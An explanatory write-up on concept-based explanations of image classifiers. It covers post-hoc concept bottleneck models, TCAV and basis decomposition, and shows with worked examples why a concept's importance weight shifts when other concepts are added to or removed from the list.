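# How concept importance scores depend on the concept set in post-hoc concept bottleneck models

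## What is a concept-based explanation, and who chooses the concepts?

A concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network responds to, using properties that people can name, such as "striped", "wooden" or "grass". It is usually a list of these properties, each with a number for how much it counts towards one of the network's answers. Researchers developed the approach mainly for image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories, and most of the evidence about it comes from these programs.

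*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The explanation of its answer "bedroom" consists of scores for 37 concepts, from bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3) and sofa (−1.3) down to flower (−0.1). The score for sky is more surprising than the score for bed, since windowpane has a separate entry (+0.8). To understand why sky appears, a reader needs to know how the scores are calculated and that "sky" was on a list before the calculation began, because the method can score only the concepts it is given.

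### From a photograph to a score

Suppose a network sorts photographs into scene types, one of which is "pasture", and it receives a picture of cows on a hillside. The picture passes through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last produces a score for every scene type. The list produced by a chosen layer, often the second to last, is the picture's *embedding*. It may have several hundred entries, and an individual entry need not mean anything to a person.

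A *concept* is a property that a person can name and use to label a picture. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists the usual kinds: the character of a whole scene ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For the pasture network, plausible concepts are grass, cow and fence.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connected such words with embeddings by introducing the *concept vector*, which they call a concept activation vector (CAV). An analyst collects some photographs that show grass and some random ones, runs both groups through the network, and finds the flat boundary that best separates their embeddings. The concept vector for grass is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the grass side. The network doesn't need to have been trained with "grass" as a label, and a few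 examples can be enough. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. They note that any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so they repeat the training many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its results are consistent.

A *concept activation* is the score of one picture on one concept. It is usually the inner product of the picture's embedding and the concept vector, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. In a toy example with three-number embeddings, the hillside has the embedding (2, 0, 1) and the grass vector is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), so the hillside scores 1.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.2 for grass. A car park with the embedding (0, 3, 0.5) scores 0.6.

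A single image reveals little about how a network behaves in general, so the analyst computes activations for a collection of images, called the *probe dataset*. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) write in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* that people must supply two things, the probe dataset and the list of concepts. The probe dataset is usually different from the one used to train the network. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, analysts have chosen it almost entirely based on which datasets have concept labels.

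What remains is to turn activations into importance scores, and the common tool is a *linear model*, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. For the pasture network it might come out as

pasture score ≈ 1.5 × grass + 2.0 × cow + 0.4 × fence − 1.0

The multipliers are called *weights*. Fitting the model means choosing the weights and the constant term so that the sums are as close as possible to a target across the probe dataset. Each weight is the change in the predicted score when that activation rises by one and the others stay fixed. Statisticians interpreted such weights as the importance of each input long before anyone applied them to concepts.

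The condition that the other activations stay fixed rarely holds in photographs. Two quantities are *correlated* when they tend to rise and fall together. The usual measure runs from −1, for perfect opposition, through 0 to 1, for perfect agreement. Cows mostly stand on grass, so the activations for cow and grass will correlate positively across most collections of photographs. Kim and colleagues observe that vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in partly the same direction, which can add to the correlation. If cow and grass nearly always appear together, few photographs can separate their contributions.

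### Concepts built into the network

The pasture network learned its task without any list of concepts, and the analyst looks for grass and cows in it afterwards. Concepts can also be built in from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older way of doing this. Each training example includes a picture, labels for the concepts in it, and the right answer. One part of the model, *g*, predicts the concepts from the picture, and a second part, *f*, predicts the answer from the concepts. The output is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the picture *x* can affect the answer only through the predicted concepts, which are the bottleneck. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that ties each unit to its own concept. In a pasture classifier of this kind, one unit would stand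 for grass and another for cow.

The researchers tested the design on two tasks. In the first, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. On a scale from 0 to 3, its typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. In the second, it distinguished 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs and the standard network 17.5%. The bottleneck thus reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knees. Unlike a standard network, it also lets a user correct a predicted concept and see how the answer changes. When the researchers replaced two of the predicted x-ray concepts with their true values, the typical error fell to about 0.3.

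Koh and colleagues also argued against looking for concepts after a network is trained. Linear classifiers used to read the bird attributes out of the standard network had an error of about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They added that even if an analyst can read a concept out accurately, the network may not use it to produce its answer.

The obstacle was labels, because someone has to mark every concept on the training pictures. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), the original bird collection has 312 attributes, and a single annotator labelled each picture. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy, cut the list to 112 and took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of sight. The bird collection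 is one of the few with dense concept labels. Labelling the training data of a scene classifier in the same way could mean checking more than a million photographs for grass, cows and fences.

### Concepts added afterwards

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed how to build a bottleneck without concept labels on the training images. The method is "post-hoc" because it starts with a network that has already been trained. They freeze the network, compute a vector for each concept on the list, and train a simple classifier, usually a sparse linear one, on the concept activations. The pictures that define the concepts can come from a different collection, and 50 pairs per concept were enough in their experiments. They report that, on the bird task, the original kind of bottleneck needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

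They also showed how to get a concept vector without pictures of the concept. CLIP embeds images and phrases in one shared space, so its embedding of the word "grass" can serve as the concept vector for grass. This works only when the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to other networks by learning, for each concept, a direction in the network's embedding space along which the activations rise and fall with CLIP's scores for the phrase. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) still divides the field into methods that take concept labels from another dataset and methods that use a vision-language model such as CLIP to produce them.

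### Where the lists come from

When each concept required thousands of annotations, concept lists were short and rarely changed. Now a phrase can be enough to define a concept, so anyone can write a new list in an afternoon, and people have drawn their lists from several quite different sources.

Annotated image collections are the oldest of these. The best known is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing collections for *Network Dissection* (2017). It has 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of them are labelled down to the pixel, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden contains only the concepts its annotators labelled, and Bau and colleagues warn that their method will miss a concept that a network has learned if Broden lacks it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from this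 collection to classify everyday objects.

For its experiments with CLIP, "Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" took concepts from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores words and the relations between them. It collected concepts for each class name through five relations: what the thing has, what it is a kind of, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. A cat, for example, has whiskers and sharp claws. This gave 206 concepts for a ten-class task and 527 for a related task with a hundred classes. ConceptNet works well for common single words but badly for rare names. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried it on the bird species, it contained no useful concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani", and the resulting model classified only 2.19% of the birds correctly. With a list of concepts from a language model, accuracy was 74.31%.

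Domain experts supply much shorter lists. The ten knee concepts are ones that radiologists already use to grade arthritis. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts, including the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists associate with melanoma. These lists have an authority that the others lack because a profession had agreed on them before any network was involved, and no profession has a standard list for subjects such as pastures.

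Many recent methods get their concepts from a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for three lists for each class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second list is meant to include surroundings, so the one for "pasture" might well contain a barn or a tractor. A series of filters then removes phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to one another, absent from the training pictures, or impossible to reproduce from the network's embedding. For the ten-class task, the filters cut 177 concepts to 142, removing "a street", for example, because "a road" was already there. The researchers set the cut-offs mainly by trial and error, so people still choose the concepts, but less directly.

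A language model also gives a different list each time. Oikarinen and colleagues generated two lists for ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand classes, and got 4,523 concepts the first time and 4,380 the second. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the explanations changed more noticeably. In one picture, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important under both lists, but their contributions to the answer differed. They show only two pictures, which doesn't establish how often this happens. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses the same style of prompt with a later model, also reports only moderate overlap between repeated lists, with differences in wording and in how fine-grained the concepts are.

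Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call any concept list that someone fixes before training "top-down". They contrast these lists with "bottom-up" methods, which extract recurring patterns from the images and name them. They favour top-down lists, partly because one dataset can then have several. A blood specialist, for example, could write her own for classifying cells. That freedom is useful for building a classifier but more awkward for explaining what an existing network does, since the network stays the same whichever list is used.

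### Replacing a network and explaining it

The linear model can be fitted to the true labels or to the network's own scores, and this choice can change the concept weights. Suppose the pasture network wrongly labels golf courses as pastures. If the linear model is fitted to the true labels, golf courses don't count as pasture, so grass alone is a poor guide, and cow and fence get most of the weight. If the same concepts are fitted to the network's scores, golf courses do count as pasture, and grass gets a large weight. Both fits are valid. Fitting to the true labels produces a new classifier that could replace the network, and the weights describe that new classifier exactly. Fitting to the scores gives an approximate description of the original network, including its fault.

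The literature often conflates explaining an existing network with building a new interpretable model from it, because both start from the same frozen network and produce a table of concept weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues fit their models to the true labels. Oikarinen and colleagues correctly write that their explanations are not approximations, but this is true of the new model they built, not the original network. The new model's weights carry some information about the original network, since the concept activations come from that network's embeddings, but they do not show how the original last layer used those embeddings. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, fit their simple baseline to the network's predictions. Piratla and colleagues make the distinction explicit, stating that bottleneck models do not in themselves explain a given network, but that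 post-hoc ones can be adapted to do so by training the linear model to match the network's outputs.

Matching a network and predicting the data well are different goals, and the gap between them can be large outside concept methods too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple models to imitate networks that predict quantities. Some of these models matched the network closely but missed the improvements that made it better than simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Likewise, a new classifier may predict the data accurately but explain the network poorly.

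Suppose two people explain the pasture network in the second way, using the same probe photographs and fitting to the network's own scores. One uses the concepts grass, cow and fence, and the other uses grass, sheep, barn, hill and sky. Both use the same concept vector for grass. If the score for grass measures how much grass matters to this network, they should get the same number. Their numbers may differ, however, because a weight in a linear model is the effect of one concept when the other concepts in the list are held fixed, and the other concepts here are different. Piratla and colleagues found that explanations of the same network do vary with the concept set. Should the concepts that two lists share get the same scores?

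## How do post-hoc methods turn concept activations into importance scores?

Most post-hoc methods fit one linear model to all the listed concepts together, so each concept's weight depends on which other concepts are listed. Of the few exceptions, one decomposes the network's existing weights and another tests each concept separately. Researchers call all of these results "importance", but the scores measure different things and can rank the same concepts differently.

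### From concept vectors to activations

Yuksekgonul and colleagues described a method that many later methods adapt. A frozen network turns a picture *x* into an embedding *f*(*x*), and each of *N* listed concepts needs a vector. To learn a vector from labelled pictures, the researchers fit a linear support vector machine, which places the flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Alternatively, the vector can be CLIP's embedding of a phrase. CLIP handles everyday words such as "red" and "thorns" well but is less reliable on specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", and the researchers used labelled pictures for skin lesions.

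The activation of concept *i*, whose vector is *c*ᵢ, is then

activationᵢ(*x*) = ⟨*f*(*x*), *c*ᵢ⟩ / ‖*c*ᵢ‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, and ‖*c*ᵢ‖² is the squared length of the concept vector, which is its inner product with itself. The toy grass vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) has a squared length of 1.01, so dividing by it lowers the hillside's activation for grass only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.18. The division matters more when concept vectors differ a lot in length. Doubling a vector's length halves its activations, so its weight in the linear model must double to produce the same effect.

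Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this step as projecting the embedding onto the space that the concept vectors span, but their formula computes each activation from a single concept vector. Adding "cow" to the list therefore doesn't change any activation for "grass", though it can affect the importance score for "grass" during fitting.

### The sparse linear fit

Each picture now has *N* activations in place of its embedding. The linear model has one weight for every pairing of a concept with a class, which adds up quickly. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, needs 17,000 weights for a list of 170 concepts. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

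average prediction error + (λ / *NK*) × [α‖*w*‖₁ + (1 − α)‖*w*‖₂²]

where *K* is the number of classes. The prediction error is large when the model gives a low probability to the right label. The rest of the expression is the *elastic-net penalty*, a charge for using large weights or many of them, and λ sets how heavy the charge is.

The penalty combines an L1 part, ‖*w*‖₁, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 part, ‖*w*‖₂², which is the sum of their squares. For the pasture model's weights of 1.5, 2.0 and 0.4, these are 3.9 and 6.41. Under L1, the first small increase in a weight adds as much to the penalty as any later increase of the same size. A concept that improves the predictions by less than this added penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. Under L2, a tiny weight adds almost nothing and a large one adds a great deal, so large weights shrink but few reach zero.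 If two concepts carry the same information, L1 gives the same penalty for weights of 2 and 0 as for weights of 1 and 1. L2 gives 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it favours splitting the weight between the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely L1.

A concept gets a zero in the resulting table when it adds too little to the predictions, given the other concepts and the chosen λ, so the network may still use that concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned λ on held-out images, and a different value would leave a different number of concepts with nonzero weights. Because the penalty is divided by *N*, each weight is also penalized less as the concept list gets longer.

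The concepts with the largest weights often look sensible. For malignant skin lesions, they are blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for. For the class "rose", they are flower, thorns and red. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the weights may still not reflect causal effects, because estimating those would require accounting for how the concepts interact.

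Within the new classifier, however, changing a weight has a predictable effect. The researchers trained classifiers on misleading pictures, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table", and scaling up the other positive weights to compensate, raised average accuracy over ten such cases from 65.6% to 75.0%. Further training on pictures like those in the test reached 85.9%. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and removed any that seemed unlikely to help in general, which took about 34 seconds per case. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. People can evidently read these weights well enough to repair the classifier, but the experiments don't show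 how well the same weights describe the network underneath.

### The cost in accuracy, and the residual

Replacing an embedding with a list of concept activations discards information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the loss on six tasks:

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 170, from labelled pictures | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
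| CIFAR-10 | 206, from phrases | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 170, from labelled pictures | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527, from phrases | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff, objects in scenes | Broden, from labelled pictures | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| COCO-Stuff | 822, from phrases | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| CUB, bird species | 112, from labelled pictures | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
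| HAM10000, skin lesions | 8, from labelled pictures | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 8, from labelled pictures | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures for CIFAR and the birds are accuracies. The skin lesion figures are the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.947 on HAM10000 doesn't mean 94.7% of diagnoses were right. The COCO-Stuff figures are mean average precision, which measures how consistently pictures containing an object rank above those without it.

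Accuracy drops most on CIFAR-100, by 18 percentage points. The researchers suspect that 170 general concepts are too few to tell a hundred classes apart, and the longer list of phrases does recover 8 of those points. They also write that eight concepts are enough to match the original network on both skin datasets. Their results support this for HAM10000, but on ISIC the score falls from 0.821 to 0.736.

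Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version for cases where the concepts are not enough to predict accurately. They fit the concept weights as before and freeze them, then train a second linear model, the *residual predictor*, on the full embedding and add its scores to those of the bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, this raises accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680, close to the original model's 0.701.

The hybrid has the same concept weights as the plain bottleneck, because the researchers fixed them before training the residual, but its answers also depend on the residual, which no concept describes. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid classifies 68% of the pictures correctly and the bottleneck alone 52%, so the concepts alone would have been wrong for nearly a quarter of the hybrid's correct answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ in the hybrid, and that the residual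 may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. They also found that the residual mostly changes the bottleneck's low-confidence answers, and that these changes corrected mistakes. Editing also works less well in the hybrid. In the experiment with misleading pictures, removing a concept and rescaling the rest gained 5.8 points in the hybrid and 9.3 in the plain bottleneck, because the residual can still carry information about the dog.

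### Label-free models

For networks other than CLIP's own, Oikarinen and colleagues learn, for each phrase, a direction whose activations follow CLIP's scores across the training pictures. To measure the match, they rescale both sets of numbers to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every number, and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. Cubing turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the match depends mainly on the pictures in which the concept is strongest. They drop a phrase if its best direction has a similarity below 0.45 on held-out pictures.

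The last step is again an elastic-net fit to the true labels with α at 0.99. This time the researchers choose λ so that each class keeps between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. In their 4,505-concept ImageNet model, more than 99% of the weights for each class are zero. The range is set by how much people can comfortably read, so the length of an explanation doesn't measure how many concepts the network uses.

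The label-free model is fairly close in accuracy to the original networks, with 65.1% against 70.1% on CIFAR-100, 43.7% against 48.6% on the scene collection Places365, and 72.0% against 76.1% on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues list the earlier post-hoc method at 43.2% on CIFAR-100, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who developed that method, report 52.0%, and 60.0% with phrases, which makes the label-free model's improvement over it considerably smaller. Without the limit on the number of weights, the label-free model reaches 48.3% on Places365 and 74.1% on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version practically uninterpretable because the ten largest contributions account for almost none of a decision.

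A label-free direction can be only as good as the CLIP scores it is trained to match. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, report that the predicted concepts often do not match the picture, and that some listed concepts, such as "loud music", describe nothing visible. They replace CLIP's scores with the output of an object detector, a program that draws a box around each thing it finds. They keep a concept only if the detector finds it with enough confidence in at least one training picture. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random directions can give competitive accuracy, so accuracy alone would not reveal such mismatches.

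*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes these methods in a common form, as a set of concept directions followed by a linear classifier. In the post-hoc model the directions come from a prepared bank of concepts, and in the label-free model they come from phrases that a language model wrote. The common form does not specify what the classifier should predict.

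### Fitting the network's own scores

Piratla and colleagues adapted the post-hoc and label-free models to explain an existing network by changing the target from the true labels to the network's *logits*, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. They call the adaptations Y-CBM and O-CBM, after the original papers' first authors.

Y-CBM takes its concept activations directly from CLIP and fits a linear model that predicts the explained network's scores from them, so it uses only the network's outputs. A large weight for grass means that the pasture score tends to rise with CLIP's score for grass when the other concepts stay fixed. This could happen even if the network responds to something that accompanies grass rather than to grass itself. O-CBM first learns a direction for grass in the explained network's own embedding space, as in the label-free method, and uses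 activations along that direction. Its weights are therefore tied to information that the network encodes, though the network may not use that information.

This choice can change the explanation a great deal. Piratla and colleagues applied both methods to a network trained on Places365, using the same 730 concepts and probe dataset. For each class, they show the two highest-ranked concepts and any obvious mistake from the top ten. For "pasture", Y-CBM gave field, grass and ear, while O-CBM gave shaft, hoof and exhibitor. For comparison, they fitted a linear model to the network's scores using human annotations of the concepts instead of activations, which gave horse, sheep and grass. All three used the same network and concept list, so the differences must come from how each method measured and fitted the concepts.

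A linear model with many concepts can fit the logits well even when its concept vectors are poor, because it can adjust its weights to make up for them. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) prevents this by building a substitute for the network's last layer from the concept vectors and importance scores exactly as a method reports them, with no parameters left to fit. It then evaluates the substitute's output.

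### Taking the network's weights apart

If the concept vectors belong to the second-to-last layer, there is a more direct route. The last layer of most image classifiers is itself linear. It computes the score for class *k* as *w*ₖ · *f*(*x*) + *b*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is a list of weights as long as the embedding, the dot stands for the inner product and *b*ₖ is a constant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write this class vector as a sum of concept vectors plus whatever is left over:

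*w*ₖ = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*c*ₙ + *r*

They choose the coefficients *s* to make the remainder *r* as short as possible, and each coefficient is the importance score of its concept.

Suppose the pasture class has the vector (2.8, −0.6, 0.9), the grass vector is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) as before, and the cow vector is (1, −1, 0). The best coefficients are 2 for grass and 1 for cow, with a remainder of (0.2, 0.2, −0.3) that is at right angles to both. The hillside, with the embedding (2, 0, 1), has a pasture score of 6.5 before adding the constant, of which 4.4 comes from grass, 2.0 from cow and 0.1 from the remainder. The parts always add up to the network's actual score, so this explanation shows how much the concepts leave out, which a bottleneck trained on labels does not.

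The method is closely related to fitting the logits. When a weighted sum of concept vectors replaces *w*ₖ, the error on a picture is *r* · *f*(*x*), apart from the constant. A regression on the logits makes this error small across the probe dataset, so directions in which those pictures hardly vary have little effect on the fit. Zhou and colleagues make *r* itself short, so they weight every direction equally and need no pictures once they have the concept vectors. Both methods fit all the concepts jointly, so removing one concept can change the coefficients of the others. If cow were missing from the toy list, the coefficient for grass would rise from 2 to about 2.7.

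Zhou and colleagues took 660 objects and parts from Broden, learned a vector for each from the pixel-level labels, and scaled every vector to length one. They added concepts to the sum one at a time, each time choosing the one that shortened the remainder most. They allowed only positive coefficients because people find negated concepts harder to understand, so the explanations cannot show that a concept counts against a class.

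In one photograph of a living room, wall accounted for 24.8% of the score, sofa for 9.3%, table for 6.25% and the remainder for 40.2%. The remainder was usually larger, averaging 65.9% for scene classification with the image network ResNet-50, which suggests that the 660 concepts miss most of what the network does. Zhou and colleagues add that even a very large list of concepts might not reduce the remainder to zero, since a network may rely on visual features that correspond to no human concept.

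Crowdworkers also compared explanations of the same answer. On average, they found the concept explanations more reasonable than plain heatmaps, which only highlight the parts of a picture that mattered. This is useful evidence about readability, but it can't show that the network uses the named concepts, because the workers had no way of checking.

### Testing one concept at a time

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors, fits no model across the list at all. For a given picture, it measures how fast the score for a class changes when the embedding moves a small distance in the direction of the concept. This rate of change is

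*S* = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where *h*ₖ is the part of the network that turns the embedding into the score for class *k*, ∇*h*ₖ is its gradient (the list of its rates of change in each entry of the embedding), and *v* is the concept vector scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

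Only the sign of *S* matters, so a picture in which stripes barely affect the prediction counts as much as one in which they are decisive. A score of 0.9 therefore shows that a concept pushes consistently in one direction, but not how strongly it pushes. A concept passes Kim and colleagues' consistency check only if its scores over the repeated trainings differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score for grass is the same whether the analyst tests three concepts or a thousand, because the calculation doesn't use the other concepts on the list. Kim and colleagues also describe an exception, *relative* concept vectors, for which the contrasting pictures show other chosen concepts instead of random content. A relative vector for "striped" might separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones, so it depends on which alternatives the analyst picked. They used such vectors in many of their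 own experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras.

TCAV scores each concept independently of the others in the list, so it can't separate a concept's own contribution from that of a similar concept. In the toy example, the inner product of the pasture class vector with the grass vector is 2.72. About 2.0 of this comes from the grass component, and the other 0.7 arises because the grass and cow vectors point partly the same way. A concept that the network doesn't use can therefore get a high score because its vector is similar to that of a concept the network does use.

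The choice of layer also matters. According to the survey *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), TCAV works at any layer the user chooses, while Interpretable Basis Decomposition uses the second-to-last. TCAV provides little information at that layer because the remaining step is linear. Its gradient is *w*ₖ for every picture, so *S* always has the same sign, and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1 whenever *S* is nonzero.

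A TCAV score is a proportion and a bottleneck weight is a multiplier, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared. Piratla and colleagues instead compare methods by their concept rankings.

### Weights and contributions

A bottleneck weight applies to a whole class and is the same for every picture. To explain the model's answer for one picture, an analyst multiplies each concept's weight by the picture's activation for that concept. The product is the concept's *contribution*. In the pasture model from earlier, the weights are 1.5 for grass, 2.0 for cow and 0.4 for fence. If a picture of a hillside has activations of 2.2 for grass and 1.0 for cow, grass contributes 3.3 and cow contributes 2.0, so grass contributes more even though cow has the larger weight.

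The comparison between weights also depends on the scale of the activations. If the cow activations were all half as large, a fit without a penalty would double the weight for cow and make the same predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore rescale each concept's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that every weight refers to a change of one standard deviation. Activations below the average then become negative, and a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. For example, their model classifies one bird as a red-headed woodpecker partly because it has no rosy breast, which the explanation lists as "NOT a rosy breast".

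Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the top concepts in such explanations are present in the picture. They rebuilt the post-hoc bottleneck for the bird collection with its 112 concepts, ranked the concepts for each test picture by contribution, and checked the top one against the human annotations. The top concept was present in only 55.4% of correctly classified pictures and 49.3% of all test pictures. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". For a brown pelican, the top five included a bill shorter than the head.

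The result depends heavily on how the concepts are ranked. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by activation alone, the top one was present in 85.4% of the correctly classified pictures, and when they ranked by weight alone, in 48.5%. The most strongly activated concepts are thus usually present, and most of the mismatches appear once the weights are used. Aysel and colleagues base their conclusion on contributions because these determine the model's answer. Their measure counts every absent concept as a failure, although some may be legitimate evidence, as with the missing rosy breast. Even then, an explanation that simply lists "white throat" as a reason is misleading, since a reader will take it to mean that the bird has one.

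They also checked whether a concept's activation comes from the right part of the picture. For each of the 89 concepts that belong to a body part, they marked the region that contributed most to the activation and recorded whether it contained the centre of that part. A region covering a twelfth of the picture contained the centre for 13.3% of the top-ranked concepts, compared with about 8% for a region chosen at random. A region covering half the picture contained it for 59%, compared with 50% by chance. So even when a bird has a yellow throat, the "yellow throat" activation may come largely from other parts of the picture.

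## Why does one concept's weight change when another is added or removed?

Adding a concept changes an existing concept's weight by an amount that depends on how closely the two are related and how much weight the new one gets. The two-concept case can be worked out by hand, and the same arithmetic applies to longer lists.

### Fitting two concepts together

Suppose an analyst explains the pasture network by fitting a linear model to its pasture logit. She arranges the concept activations in a table *X*, with one row per probe picture and one column per concept, and the logits in a column *y*. *Ordinary least squares* picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If every column has a mean of zero, these weights are

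*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

Each entry of *X*ᵀ*y* measures how one concept's activation varies with the logit, ignoring the other concepts. The matrix *X*ᵀ*X* contains the same measure for every pair of concepts. Multiplying *X*ᵀ*y* by the inverse of this matrix corrects each concept's association with the logit for its overlap with the other concepts. Adding a concept adds a row and a column to the matrix, which can change the whole inverse and therefore every weight.

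Let *a* be the activation for grass and *b* the activation for lawn, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because lawns consist of grass. Mown grass is typical of gardens and parks, however, and the network's logit on these pictures is exactly

*y* = *a* − 0.5*b*

After division by the number of pictures, the grid has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The association with the logit is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for grass and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for lawn. The weights therefore solve two equations:

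*w*ₐ + 0.8*w*ᵦ = 0.6
0.8*w*ₐ + *w*ᵦ = 0.3

The solution is a weight of 1 for grass and −0.5 for lawn, which recovers the network's formula. When the list has only one concept, there is no other concept to correct for, so the weight equals the association.

| Concepts listed | Weight of grass | Weight of lawn | Share of the logit's variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and lawn | 1.0 | −0.5 | 100% |
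| Grass only | 0.6 | | 80% |
| Lawn only | | +0.3 | 20% |

The weight of lawn changes sign even though the network, the pictures and the concept vector for lawn stay the same. Both weights are correct. Among pictures with equal grass activations, those with more lawn have lower pasture scores. Across all the pictures, those with more lawn also tend to have more grass, which raises the score by more than the lawn lowers it.

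*Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) calls such a reversal *Simpson's paradox* and gives the condition for it in terms of correlations. Here grass has a correlation of 0.89 with the logit, and lawn has a correlation of 0.8 with grass. If lawn were related to the logit only through grass, its correlation with the logit would be 0.89 × 0.8, or about 0.7. It is actually only 0.45, so lawn has a negative weight for pasture once grass is in the concept set. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar case from market research, in which younger people might be less likely to buy a gadget overall but more likely to buy it than older people with the same income.

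Lawn alone explains only a fifth of the variance. Such a poor fit can be a warning, but not a reliable one. If the correlation were 0.95 and the logit were *a* − 0.1*b*, lawn alone would explain 88% of the variance with a weight of +0.85, but its weight would still be negative (−0.1) with grass on the list.

### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the change follows from splitting grass into a part that lawn predicts and a remainder *u* that is uncorrelated with lawn:

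*a* = 0.8*b* + *u*

Substituting this into the logit gives

*y* = 0.8*b* + *u* − 0.5*b* = 0.3*b* + *u*

Since *u* is uncorrelated with *b*, it can't help or hinder a fit that uses only *b*, and the least-squares weight is 0.3. The same steps work for a list of any length. When the analyst drops one concept, each remaining concept has

new weight = old weight + *δ* × old weight of the dropped concept

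where *δ* is the weight that the remaining concept gets in a separate fit, which predicts the dropped concept from all the remaining ones. For grass, this gives 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6. If the analyst drops several concepts at once, each contributes a product of this kind. Reading the formula backwards gives the effect of adding a concept.

Ding calls this Cochran's formula, though Cochran himself credited it to Ronald Fisher. Econometricians know it as the *omitted-variable bias* formula. Ding stresses that it is pure linear algebra. It holds however the network produces its logits, even if they are not close to linear in the concepts.

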